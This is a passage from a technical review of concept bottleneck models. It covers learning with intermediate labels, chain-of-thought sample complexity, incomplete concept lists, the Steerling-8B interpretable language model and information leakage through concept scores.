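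Gradient training does badly here because a nearly correct rule is no more accurate than random guessing. With 128 bits, a rule that uses 63 of the 64 right positions is correct half the time, because the missing bit reverses the answer whenever it is 1. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose the 64 positions.

The intermediate labels give the parity (odd or even) of each successive pair of relevant positions, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. Each label in the first level depends on only two bits, and 128 positions contain only 8,128 pairs. Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels a simple recurrent network can learn the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the length of the string. As in independent training of a bottleneck, each step receives the correct earlier results during training but the network's own results in use. They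 showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so if each of 63 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the final error rate is at most 6.3%.

In this example, the labels mainly save computation. A few hundred strings with final answers would almost certainly determine the 64 positions, and a program could solve for them by treating each string as an equation. The more general theorem rules out such shortcuts by using standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. Under these assumptions, there are tasks that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from final answers even slightly better than chance, but that a network can learn from intermediate labels. The theorem also shows that, with suitable intermediate labels, a network can learn every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. However, whoever supplies the labels must already know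 a good deal about the solution to label the right steps.

### Hints about shapes

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) had already reported a similar effect. Each image contained three simple shapes, drawn from ten kinds, on a 64-by-64 grid of black or white pixels. The researchers rotated the shapes by quarter turns and doubled the size of some. The task was to decide whether all three shapes were the same kind. When the researchers supplied the kinds directly, a small network quickly learned to compare them without error. Most standard methods, including decision trees and an early convolutional network, did no better than chance when given only the pixels.

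They then built a network in two parts. The first part processed each of 64 squares in the image and produced 11 numbers per square, one for each kind of shape and one for an empty square. The second part computed the answer from these numbers. With hints, they trained the first part to identify the shape in each square and then trained the second part on its outputs, which is sequential training of a concept bottleneck. Without hints, they trained both parts together on the final answer.

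| Training images | Test error with hints | Test error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

The version without hints fitted all three training sets perfectly, but at 20,000 images it had memorised the answers and learned almost nothing that carried over to new images. Another version without hints still had an error of 27.5% after training on more than a million freshly generated images. Gülçehre and Bengio suspected that training was getting stuck even though good solutions existed.

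Better training methods later removed most of the difficulty. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, reached 1% error on 80,000 images with a plain five-layer network and no hints. They used four newer techniques, including batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Hints still lowered the error, but they were no longer necessary for a network to learn the task.

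Ramapuram and Webb also made a harder task, in which eight symbols of four kinds must form matching pairs. A standard 34-layer network averaged 79% accuracy, while a network they designed to tally local patterns across the image reached 100%, again without labels for the symbols. So people can also build knowledge about a task into the network's design.

### Few concepts with little noise

Koh and colleagues calculated the saving for a simple linear case. The input consists of d numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a single regression from inputs to target. The measure is excess error, the amount by which a model's average squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training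 examples n grows, they proved that

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the end-to-end model}} \le \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.18.

The end-to-end regression estimates 100 weights from targets that contain both kinds of noise, which gives an excess error of about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck, the larger noise, σ_Y², affects only the 10 weights from concepts to target, and only the concept noise affects the 100 weights from the inputs to each concept. If we swap the two variances, the bound rises to about 0.92 and the bottleneck's advantage nearly disappears.

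Even with a ratio of 0.18, the two models' total errors may differ little, because noise keeps both at 1.1 or above. The figures below come from Koh and colleagues' exact formulas, with an input variance of 1.

| Examples | Excess error, end to end | Excess error, bottleneck | Total error, end to end | Total error, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 2.21 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 1.111 | 1.102 |

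The labels nearly halve the total error with 200 examples and reduce it by less than 1% with 10,000. The comparison favors the bottleneck because each half gets its own set of n examples. An end-to-end model with 2n examples would have about half the excess error, which would double the bound to 0.36. The proof also assumes that the input affects the target only through the concepts. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the bottleneck could have an error that no amount of data would remove.

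On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the data performed about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. But each image in that quarter must be labeled with ten findings as well as a grade, so the bottleneck uses 2.75 times as many labels as the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues argue that needing fewer images can justify the extra labels in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive procedure on a patient, while a doctor who is already looking at an image can easily add findings.

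They found no comparable saving on the birds, where the joint model had at most a slight advantage when data were scarce. This may be partly because they set the labels by majority vote within each species, so all training photographs of a species have the same 112 attribute labels. Once the species is known, these labels add nothing about the individual photograph, whereas two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

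### Worked solutions and final answers

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question for models that write out steps before they answer. In its framework, a fixed rule reads the text so far and adds one symbol. It does this T times, and the last symbol is the answer. The training examples contain either the whole sequence or only the answer.

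If the family of possible rules has VC dimension D, learning from answers alone takes at most about D·T examples, and Joshi and colleagues constructed families that require that many. In the simplest of these, the rule contains a secret code of T binary digits, and question i asks for digit i. The worked solution to any question writes out the first T − 1 digits of the code before giving the answer. One worked solution therefore reveals nearly the whole code, while an answer alone reveals one digit. If T = 1,000, a learner that has seen fewer than 500 answers must guess on more than half of the questions, and about half of those guesses will be wrong.

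Joshi and colleagues showed that learning with the steps visible takes at most about D·log T examples. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the dependence on T for every family with a finite VC dimension. They also showed that without the steps, the number of examples needed can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the family. So seeing the steps of a long solution does not necessarily reduce the number of examples by much.

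The size of the family limits the gap. Joshi and colleagues proved that for a finite family F, (2/ε)(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) examples with answers alone are enough, however many steps there are. Any network stored on a computer belongs to a finite family, but this limit can be too high to be useful. For a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln |F| is about 11 billion.

Language models choose each symbol partly at random, so a worked solution shows only one of many sequences that the model could have produced. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) studied this case in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, measuring error by how far the predicted probabilities of the answer are from the true ones. If a learner that sees only answers must reach exactly the same accuracy as one that also sees the steps, the advantage of seeing the steps has no general limit. If the answer-only learner's error may be larger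 by a certain constant factor, it needs at most about T/ε times as many examples.

In a more natural case, the probability of each symbol depends on a weighted sum of the last d symbols. When the answer comes after d² steps, learning from answers alone takes on the order of d²/ε examples, while learning from full solutions takes at most about d/ε, ignoring logarithms. For d = 100, that is roughly 100 times fewer examples. Full solutions also make it possible to learn in polynomial time, which is impossible from answers alone under the common assumption that parity is hard to learn from noisy answers, where the shortcut of solving equations no longer works.

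All of these results count a worked solution as one example, although it contains T labels. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, instead counted each label and let the learner choose which steps to ask about. Their method learns short stretches of a calculation and joins them. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any power of T, whereas labeling every step takes at least on the order of T labels. But the proof requires each step to be deterministic and to depend only on the current state and the next input.

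### When the steps are harder than the answer

As Doron-Arad and colleagues point out, a learner that sees the steps can always ignore them, so extra labels can't increase the number of examples that the best possible learner needs. But learning the steps can be harder than learning the answer. Joshi and colleagues constructed families of rules in which a single step is arbitrarily hard to learn, yet the answer after two steps is the same for every rule in the family. Learning the answer therefore requires no examples, and learning the steps is unnecessary. Hanneke and colleagues found a family with infinite VC dimension in which the answer needs no examples when the number of steps is even, but is impossible to learn when the number is odd, even from full solutions.

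A bottleneck can't ignore the intermediate steps as freely as the learners in these theorems can. Suppose the first concept is the parity of a hidden set of pixels, and the second is the same parity, but flipped whenever the image is bright. The task is to say whether the two concepts differ, which is the same as saying whether the image is bright. An end-to-end network can learn this from a few examples, but an independent or sequential bottleneck has to learn the hidden parity first, even though the two concepts fully determine the answer. Joint training with a small λ could avoid this problem by letting the concept units drift from their labels, but the units would then no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

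### Learnability, readability and safety

The theorems about training concern errors in the final answer. They don't require steps that a person can understand, so "the parity of positions 3 and 17" works as well in the proofs as "bone spur" would. They also don't require the trained model to compute its answer from the labelled steps. If a hospital trained a network with an auxiliary loss on the findings, it could delete the outputs for those findings after training and get exactly the same grades.

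Hanneke and colleagues' proof goes further because their learner can reproduce the whole sequence of steps. But the proof assumes that the steps in the training data actually produced the answers. If doctors left the real reason for a decision out of their notes, a model could learn to reproduce the notes and leave out the reason too.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound is the most relevant to safety because it limits how often a system fails. But ε is an average over all inputs, so a system can meet a strict limit and still fail often for a small group of patients. The guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so they would not have covered the retinal system's many wrong referrals on scans from an unfamiliar device.

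## Incomplete concept sets and the cost in accuracy

A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when its encoder mispredicts a concept or when the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires. More data or a better image network can reduce mispredictions, but neither can add a missing concept to the list.

### Completeness

A list of concepts is complete for a task if, once we know the true value of every concept, the input adds nothing that helps predict the output. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition as

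$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) \approx 0$$

where X is the input, Y the correct output and C the true concept values. H is the uncertainty that remains about Y, in bits, once we know whatever stands after the bar.

Espinosa Zarlenga's example of an incomplete list is a classifier that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Suppose that 100 photographs show 40 dogs, 30 lizards and 30 newts, and that the only concepts are "lays eggs" and "has four legs". Lizards and newts have the same values for both concepts, so a bottleneck that receives the true values must give all 60 the same answer. It will be wrong about at least 30, which limits its accuracy to 70%, while an ordinary network that picks up the scales could reach 100%. For 60% of the photographs, the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the animal, which the picture removes, so I(Y;X|C) is 0.6 bits.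 Adding "scales" reduces it to zero.

The 70% limit holds for true yes-or-no values. If the "lays eggs" unit outputs 0.95 for lizards and 0.85 for newts, the label predictor can use the difference to tell them apart, which is called information leakage.

Completeness also depends on the input. If the photographs were too blurred to tell a lizard from a newt, the two original concepts would be complete, because an ordinary network could do no better. Leaving out a concept therefore lowers accuracy only when the input contains the missing information.

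Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Knee arthritis is a favourable case because radiologists use the ten findings directly when they assign a grade.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared their bottleneck models with three other networks. The first, the standard model, learned only from the final labels but had a layer with one unit per concept. The second lacked this layer, and the third had an auxiliary loss on the concepts. The tasks were to predict the knee grades and the bird species, with 11,788 photographs in the bird dataset.

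| Model | Knee grade, error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Auxiliary loss | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The knee errors are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3, so a typical prediction is off by a little less than half a grade. The joint bottleneck's error is about 5% lower than the standard model's. This difference is small but larger than the variation between training runs, where two standard deviations were 0.004 for the joint model and 0.006 for the standard one.

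On the bird photographs, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard model's, and the other two bottlenecks' error rates were between six and seven points higher. Removing the narrow layer from the standard model made almost no difference to its accuracy, so the narrow layer doesn't explain the gap.

However, the standard model never received the concept labels. The network with an auxiliary loss did, so comparing the joint bottleneck with that network gives a better estimate of the bottleneck's own effect. In that comparison, the joint bottleneck lost 3.7 points on the birds and nothing measurable on the knees. Attribute labels helped the bird classifier as long as it did not have to predict species solely from the predicted attributes.

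The joint model did better than the sequential one because training could adjust its concept units to suit the task. The joint model's error on the bird task rose from 19.9% to 22.4% when Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded logits. They suspected that squashing the values made training harder.

The bird results also favour bottlenecks more than they appear to. Koh and colleagues set the labels by majority vote, so each species has its own profile of attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this makes the concept set complete by construction, since the true profile is enough to identify the species. Labels for individual birds would identify species less reliably, because a young bird may lack the adult's colours and the females of two species may look alike.

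Majority voting also changes what the encoder learns. If a branch hides a bird's belly, the label still gives the belly colour typical of the species. The encoder can predict that colour correctly only by using other clues to the species, so training on the attributes partly trains it to identify the species.

With a complete list of attributes, the remaining errors must come mostly from misreading them. The independent bottleneck got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or almost four per photograph, and misidentified 24% of the birds.

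*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020. Of these, 72 used the bird dataset and only six used the knee X-rays. Accuracy figures from the bird dataset have the same built-in advantage wherever the papers also used majority-voted attributes.

A bottleneck can be more accurate than a standard network when the standard network relies on cues that no longer hold at test time. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, so that the background no longer indicated the species. The standard model got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each got 48.2% wrong. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared on many backgrounds during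 training, and the encoder was less likely to associate them with any one background. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to give the same protection. A list with concepts that describe the background, such as "perches on a forest path", presumably would give less.

### With fewer concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately made the bird task incomplete. The 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size, and Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven groups at random, which left 22 attributes. An independent bottleneck then identified only 47.6% of the birds. Koh and colleagues' independent model reached 76% with the full list, but it used a different image network, so not all of the difference is due to the missing attributes.

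Across concept lists of different lengths, missing concepts reduced accuracy more in the independent bottleneck than in the joint one. The independent bottleneck's label predictor trains on true attribute values, so it never learns to use extra information in the encoder's outputs.

A model's accuracy on photographs is affected by both missing concepts and misread ones. Skirzyński and colleagues separated the two using computer-drawn robots, which a model had to sort into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they knew exactly which concepts were necessary. One was whether the feet were pointy or flat. There were five pointy and five flat varieties of feet, but only six of the ten appeared in the training pictures.

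One bottleneck used the seven concepts in the rule. Another used twelve concepts that annotators would plausibly list after studying the training pictures, with a separate concept for each of the six familiar feet in place of "pointy". For the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar foot, all six foot concepts were false, so the label predictor had no information about whether the foot was pointy. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly.

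| Concepts | Accuracy as predicted | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Seven from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Twelve from the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% |

With the seven concepts from the rule, the bottleneck model was less accurate than the ordinary network only because its encoder mispredicted concepts. For example, the encoder detected knees no better than chance. Giving the model the true values of all the concepts raised its accuracy above 88%.

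Even with the true values of all twelve concepts, the bottleneck correctly classified only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of those with familiar feet. Going by the table, the missing concept lowered accuracy by about six points and misreadings lowered it by another eight. Each of the six foot concepts was accurate and easy to check, but together they left out the property that mattered. The longer list was the incomplete one, so counting concepts is a poor way to judge a list.

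### Lists written by language models

CLIP scores can replace human labels, and a language model can write the list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three versions on the robots.

| Source of the concepts | Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | True values | 77.6% |
| Training pictures | CLIP | 71.9% |
| Language model | Automatic | 72.7% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | Automatic | 74.2% |

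All three automatic versions were 14 to 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network. The first two rows use the same twelve concepts, so CLIP's scores seem to account for most of the 5.7-point difference between them. But the researchers also switched to a type of bottleneck designed for automatic labels, which may have contributed. Even these accuracies overstate how well the automatic concepts worked, because the models depended partly on leaked information and became less accurate when they received true concept values.

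Fictional robots may be harder for CLIP than ordinary photographs, so these gaps may not be typical. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatic concepts also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks on real images, in their own designers' evaluations, and infers that the concept lists are incomplete. That may be right, but the robot results suggest another explanation. A model whose list contains every necessary concept can still do badly if its scores for those concepts are wrong. In that case, it would need better scores rather than a longer list.

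### Steerling and the problem of the next word

A language model has a much harder task than naming one of 200 birds, because it must repeatedly choose the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 100,000. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to put named concepts into such a model. Guide Labs built the model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 135,000 concepts. It is a diffusion model, so it learns by filling in hidden tokens and can write the tokens within a block of 64 in any order.

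The concept layer sits just before the final step, where an ordinary model turns a list of numbers h into a score for every token. Steerling splits h into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ. The activations uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ belong to unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The score for a token y is the product of h with that token's own vector W_y, so it splits in the same way:

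$$s = s_{\text{named}} + s_{\text{unnamed}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

The three parts are the products of k̂, û and ε with W_y.

If the concept "protein chemistry" has an activation of 0.9, and the dot product of its vector and the vector for "enzyme" is 2, the concept adds exactly 1.8 to the score for "enzyme". In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

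Only 33,732 of the concepts have names, and language models produced nearly all of them. The researchers divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with attributes such as topic, purpose and tone, which gave about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the remaining groups, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts and applied it to 11 billion passages. Another language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 meant that a concept was at least minimally present.

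The labels apply to whole passages, which for web text run to about 150 tokens. To compare them with activations on single tokens, training uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, this comes to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.

Passage labels are a very incomplete concept set for predicting the next token, because every token in a passage has the same true labels while the correct next token keeps changing. Someone who knew only that a passage was informal and about fishing could not write its next word, however reliable the labels were. The model needs another source of information for grammar, word order and most of the particular facts.

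In Steerling, the 101,196 unnamed concepts and ε carry information that the labelled concepts miss. The training program subtracts the labelled concepts' vectors from h and trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the difference. The unnamed concepts are therefore a side channel by design, even though the layer includes them among its concepts. Madsen and colleagues took the pairing of named and unnamed concepts from image and data generators with concept bottlenecks, whose designers had also found that a fixed list of concepts can't capture everything.

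The remainder ε is whatever the other two parts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original h when the model is in use. The layer therefore breaks a score down into parts without limiting what can influence it. During training, the researchers randomly drop ε part of the time to discourage the model from depending on it. They removed it altogether in a test on a smaller model, but the loss of capability was too large, so they kept it in Steerling.

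Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876 before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. It is easy to misread this as the share of a prediction that named concepts explain. The measure is

$$\frac{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}| + |s_{\text{rest}}|}$$

and the numerator includes the unnamed concepts. A model that made no use of its named concepts could score just as well. The absolute values also hide cancellation. If the three parts contribute +5, −4 and +1, the measure is 0.9, yet the total score is only 2 and half of it comes from ε.

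### What Steerling's concept layer costs

To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, both diffusion models and ordinary ones that generate text from left to right. They then fitted curves for how loss falls as computation increases. By these fits, ten times as much computation lowers a left-to-right model's loss by about 15% with the layer and 13% without it. For diffusion models, the figures are 15% and 11%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases.

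The concept list has the same length at every model size, so the layer takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicaps small models more than large ones. The steeper improvement therefore doesn't mean that concepts make large models better. The fits also extend far beyond the data, since Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest compute budget in the series. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the forecast of 2.61.

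Steerling's developers compare the full-sized model with open models that other developers released between 2023 and 2025. The figures are average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after it.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
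| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling's average score is about 11% below the mean of the other models. Madsen and colleagues describe this result as competitive because each of those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction tuning, the gap grows to about 26%. LLaDA, the other diffusion model and the one most similar to Steerling, scores 21 points higher.

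The concept layer's share of this gap is hard to estimate because Steerling also had less computation, its training text contained little mathematics or code, and for much of its training a poorly chosen schedule hid too many of the tokens. A model identical to Steerling except for the layer, trained on the same text for the same time, would be a much better comparison than six models that differ in all these ways. Until someone trains one, the small models are the best evidence that the layer reduces accuracy only slightly, and they support that claim only for a layer with a wide side channel.

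Earlier language models with concept bottlenecks had far shorter concept lists. CB-LLM, published in 2025, used concepts that ChatGPT had defined for particular datasets. Madsen and colleagues give the example of news articles, with categories such as world, sport, business and technology. A program may need almost nothing beyond these four categories to sort articles into sections, but they contain almost none of the information needed to write an article.

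A language model can have a strict bottleneck if its output is a decision instead of free text. Skirzyński and colleagues point to "typed decision models", in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a written rule turns the answers into an action. A developer might use one to decide whether a software agent may take its next step. The questions are the concepts, so a poor or incomplete list limits how good the decision can be.

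### When the cost vanishes, and what a side channel buys

A bottleneck loses little or no accuracy when the concepts define the task and the encoder can predict them accurately. Checking a finished Sudoku is an extreme case. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, so 27 yes-or-no concepts determine the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of boards, partly filled in by hand, and let each model pass low-confidence boards to a person. With 99% accuracy required on the boards a model decided alone, a standard bottleneck could decide 80% of all boards, compared with 3% for an ordinary network.

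The researchers suggest that the bottleneck did so well because it could learn the 27 checks and the rule for combining them separately. But it also had 27 extra labels for every board. A network with an auxiliary loss would have had the same labels, and in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments such a network beat every bottleneck. Without a comparison to that kind of network, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the bottleneck rather than the extra labels.

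Even with a complete list, accuracy falls when many concepts must all be right. If each of m concepts is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^m. For 27 concepts, that chance is 24% when e is 1% and 56% when e is 3%. When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the pictures from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, each concept became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards that the bottleneck could decide alone fell from 80% to 59%.

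Missing concepts cause the largest losses in accuracy, and a side channel can recover much of what is lost. On the bird task with 22 attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck and trained the model to answer correctly when it received the true attributes, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3%. The concept units predicted the attributes about as well as before. Given one bird with an attribute and one without it, they ranked the two correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% in the strict bottleneck. The extra 26 points therefore came from information that a person reading the 22 attributes would not see.

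A side channel doesn't always recover the information that an incomplete concept list leaves out. Skirzyński and colleagues used the robots to test three designs that let information bypass the concepts, and none matched the ordinary network when using the incomplete list. One of them learns its concepts and its final answer from a shared encoding of the picture. It became eight points more accurate when the researchers removed the concept losses from its training, apparently because learning the six familiar feet had made the encoding worse at representing feet in general.

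Concept embeddings, which replace each concept's single number with a vector, were less sensitive to the choice of list. They got between 83.8% and 85.8% of the robots right with all five lists, whether the concepts came from the rule, from annotators or from CLIP, while the standard bottleneck ranged from 71.9% to 84.5%. This is useful if accuracy is the only aim, but because a bad list hardly lowers the score, a developer who wants to know whether a list is complete has to test it in a model that can't bypass the list.

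## Information leakage through the bottleneck

A network can get around an incomplete list of concepts even when its only path to the output runs through the named units. In the reptile example, soft "lays eggs" scores of 0.95 and 0.85 gave away which animals were lizards and which were newts. Information leakage is whatever the predicted concepts reveal about the output beyond what the true concept labels reveal. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it in bits as

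$$I(Y;\hat C \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat C, C)$$

where Y is the correct output, C the true concept values and Ĉ the predicted ones. For the 100 photographs of dogs, lizards and newts, the true values leave an average of 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the animal. Adding the soft scores removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.6 bits.

### Wrong units, missing concepts and side channels

Leakage is different from low concept accuracy. A "bone spur" unit that is wrong about a random 20% of knees, regardless of grade, is inaccurate but doesn't leak. The "lays eggs" unit above leaks even though it is right about every lizard and newt after rounding. Even a hard unit can leak if its mistakes follow a pattern. If a hard "lays eggs" unit outputs 1 for every lizard and 0 for every newt, its wrong answers identify the newts.

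Incompleteness is a property of the concept list and the task, and it exists before anyone trains a model. Its formula, I(Y;X|C), has the input X where the leakage formula has Ĉ. Since the network computes Ĉ from X, the predicted concepts can't contain more about the output than the input does:

$$0 \le I(Y;\hat C \mid C) \le I(Y;X \mid C)$$

An incomplete concept list therefore allows leakage but does not guarantee it. With the same list, a unit that outputs 0.9 for both lizards and newts leaks nothing.

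Designers add a side channel on purpose and can blank it out to measure its effect, or delete it, but they can't remove leaked information without also changing the concept score that carries it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model has learned to encode signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases or alters those signs, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

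### Distance from a boundary

The simplest concept unit computes a weighted sum of the inner values h that it receives and squashes the result into a probability:

$$\ell = w\cdot h + b, \qquad \hat c = \sigma(\ell)$$

The points where ℓ = 0 form a flat boundary between "no" and "yes". Dividing ℓ by the length of w gives a point's signed distance from that boundary, negative on the "no" side. If w has length 1, a point at distance −1 gets a score of 0.27 and a point at distance −4 gets 0.02. Both round to "no", but the soft scores also show how far each point is from the boundary. Two units with boundaries at different angles give two such distances, which are enough to locate a point on a plane.

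Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, identified this as the source of leakage and demonstrated it with points on a plane. Each point belonged to exactly one of three concepts, and the boundary for the task cut across the concepts. A network that received the true concepts got 74.5% of the task labels right. A sequentially trained bottleneck got 95.9% right, even though its encoder identified the correct concept only 87.0% of the time. A network that received the points' coordinates did only slightly better, at 99.3%. The researchers plotted the encoder's outputs and found the original layout of the points mostly intact.

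The bottleneck's accuracy also depended on whether the encoder's outputs were bounded. They were unbounded in that test, and squashing them into the range from 0 to 1 distorted the layout more and lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The concepts and their relation to the task were the same in both versions, so neither figure measures how relevant the concepts are.

### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei and colleagues' main experiment tested an extreme case in which the concept labels contained no information. They used a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even digits and no fours or fives. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image in the training and test data, so a label predictor given the true concept labels could only guess and would be right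 50% of the time.

The researchers trained the encoder on the concept labels alone, then trained a label predictor on the encoder's two probabilities. The predictor classified 69% of the test images correctly. Because the true concept values never vary, any information about parity in the two probabilities is leakage. An accuracy of 69% on a balanced yes-or-no task requires at least 0.11 bits of information out of a possible 1.

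These bits came from the way the images vary. The images vary most along one direction in pixel space, and an image's position along it is enough to predict its parity with 86% accuracy. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" output and −0.67 with the "is a 5" output. The encoder was trained on neither digit, so it had learned only to output "no" for both, presumably as values close to 0. The differences between those values still contained some information about each image's position.

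This might have worked because fours and fives resemble other digits, so the researchers also tried concepts with no meaning. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and placed flat boundaries at random in the space of 784 pixel values. Each "concept" was the side of one boundary on which an image fell. The task was again to tell odd from even, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
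|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that predicted from the soft values of 100 meaningless concepts came within seven points of the 99% accuracy that a similar network reached from the pixels. Soft values gave higher accuracy than hard ones at every bottleneck length, and the gap grew from 3 to 14 points.

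The hard values also did far better than chance. Ten yes-or-no answers can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups, and images of the same digit often land in the same group because they tend to lie close together. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem even with hard concepts. Information that the true labels contain is not leakage under the formula above, but the practical danger is similar, because a long list of hard concepts can predict the output well even if none of them is relevant in the way its name suggests. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example with soft scores, in which a predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be a good indicator of Parkinson's disease even if actual tremors have little correlation with the disease in the data.

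### Two concepts doing the work of three

Unlike the training in the parity experiment, joint training adjusts the concept units to reduce the task loss as well as the concept loss. To study this, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were. The network received seven nonlinear functions of the numbers, such as x + sin x and the sum of the three squares.

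They measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a label predictor receives only the true signs of x and y.

| Signs of x and y | Share of examples | Chance that the answer is "yes" |
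|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1/4 | 1 |
| One positive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither positive | 1/4 | 0 |

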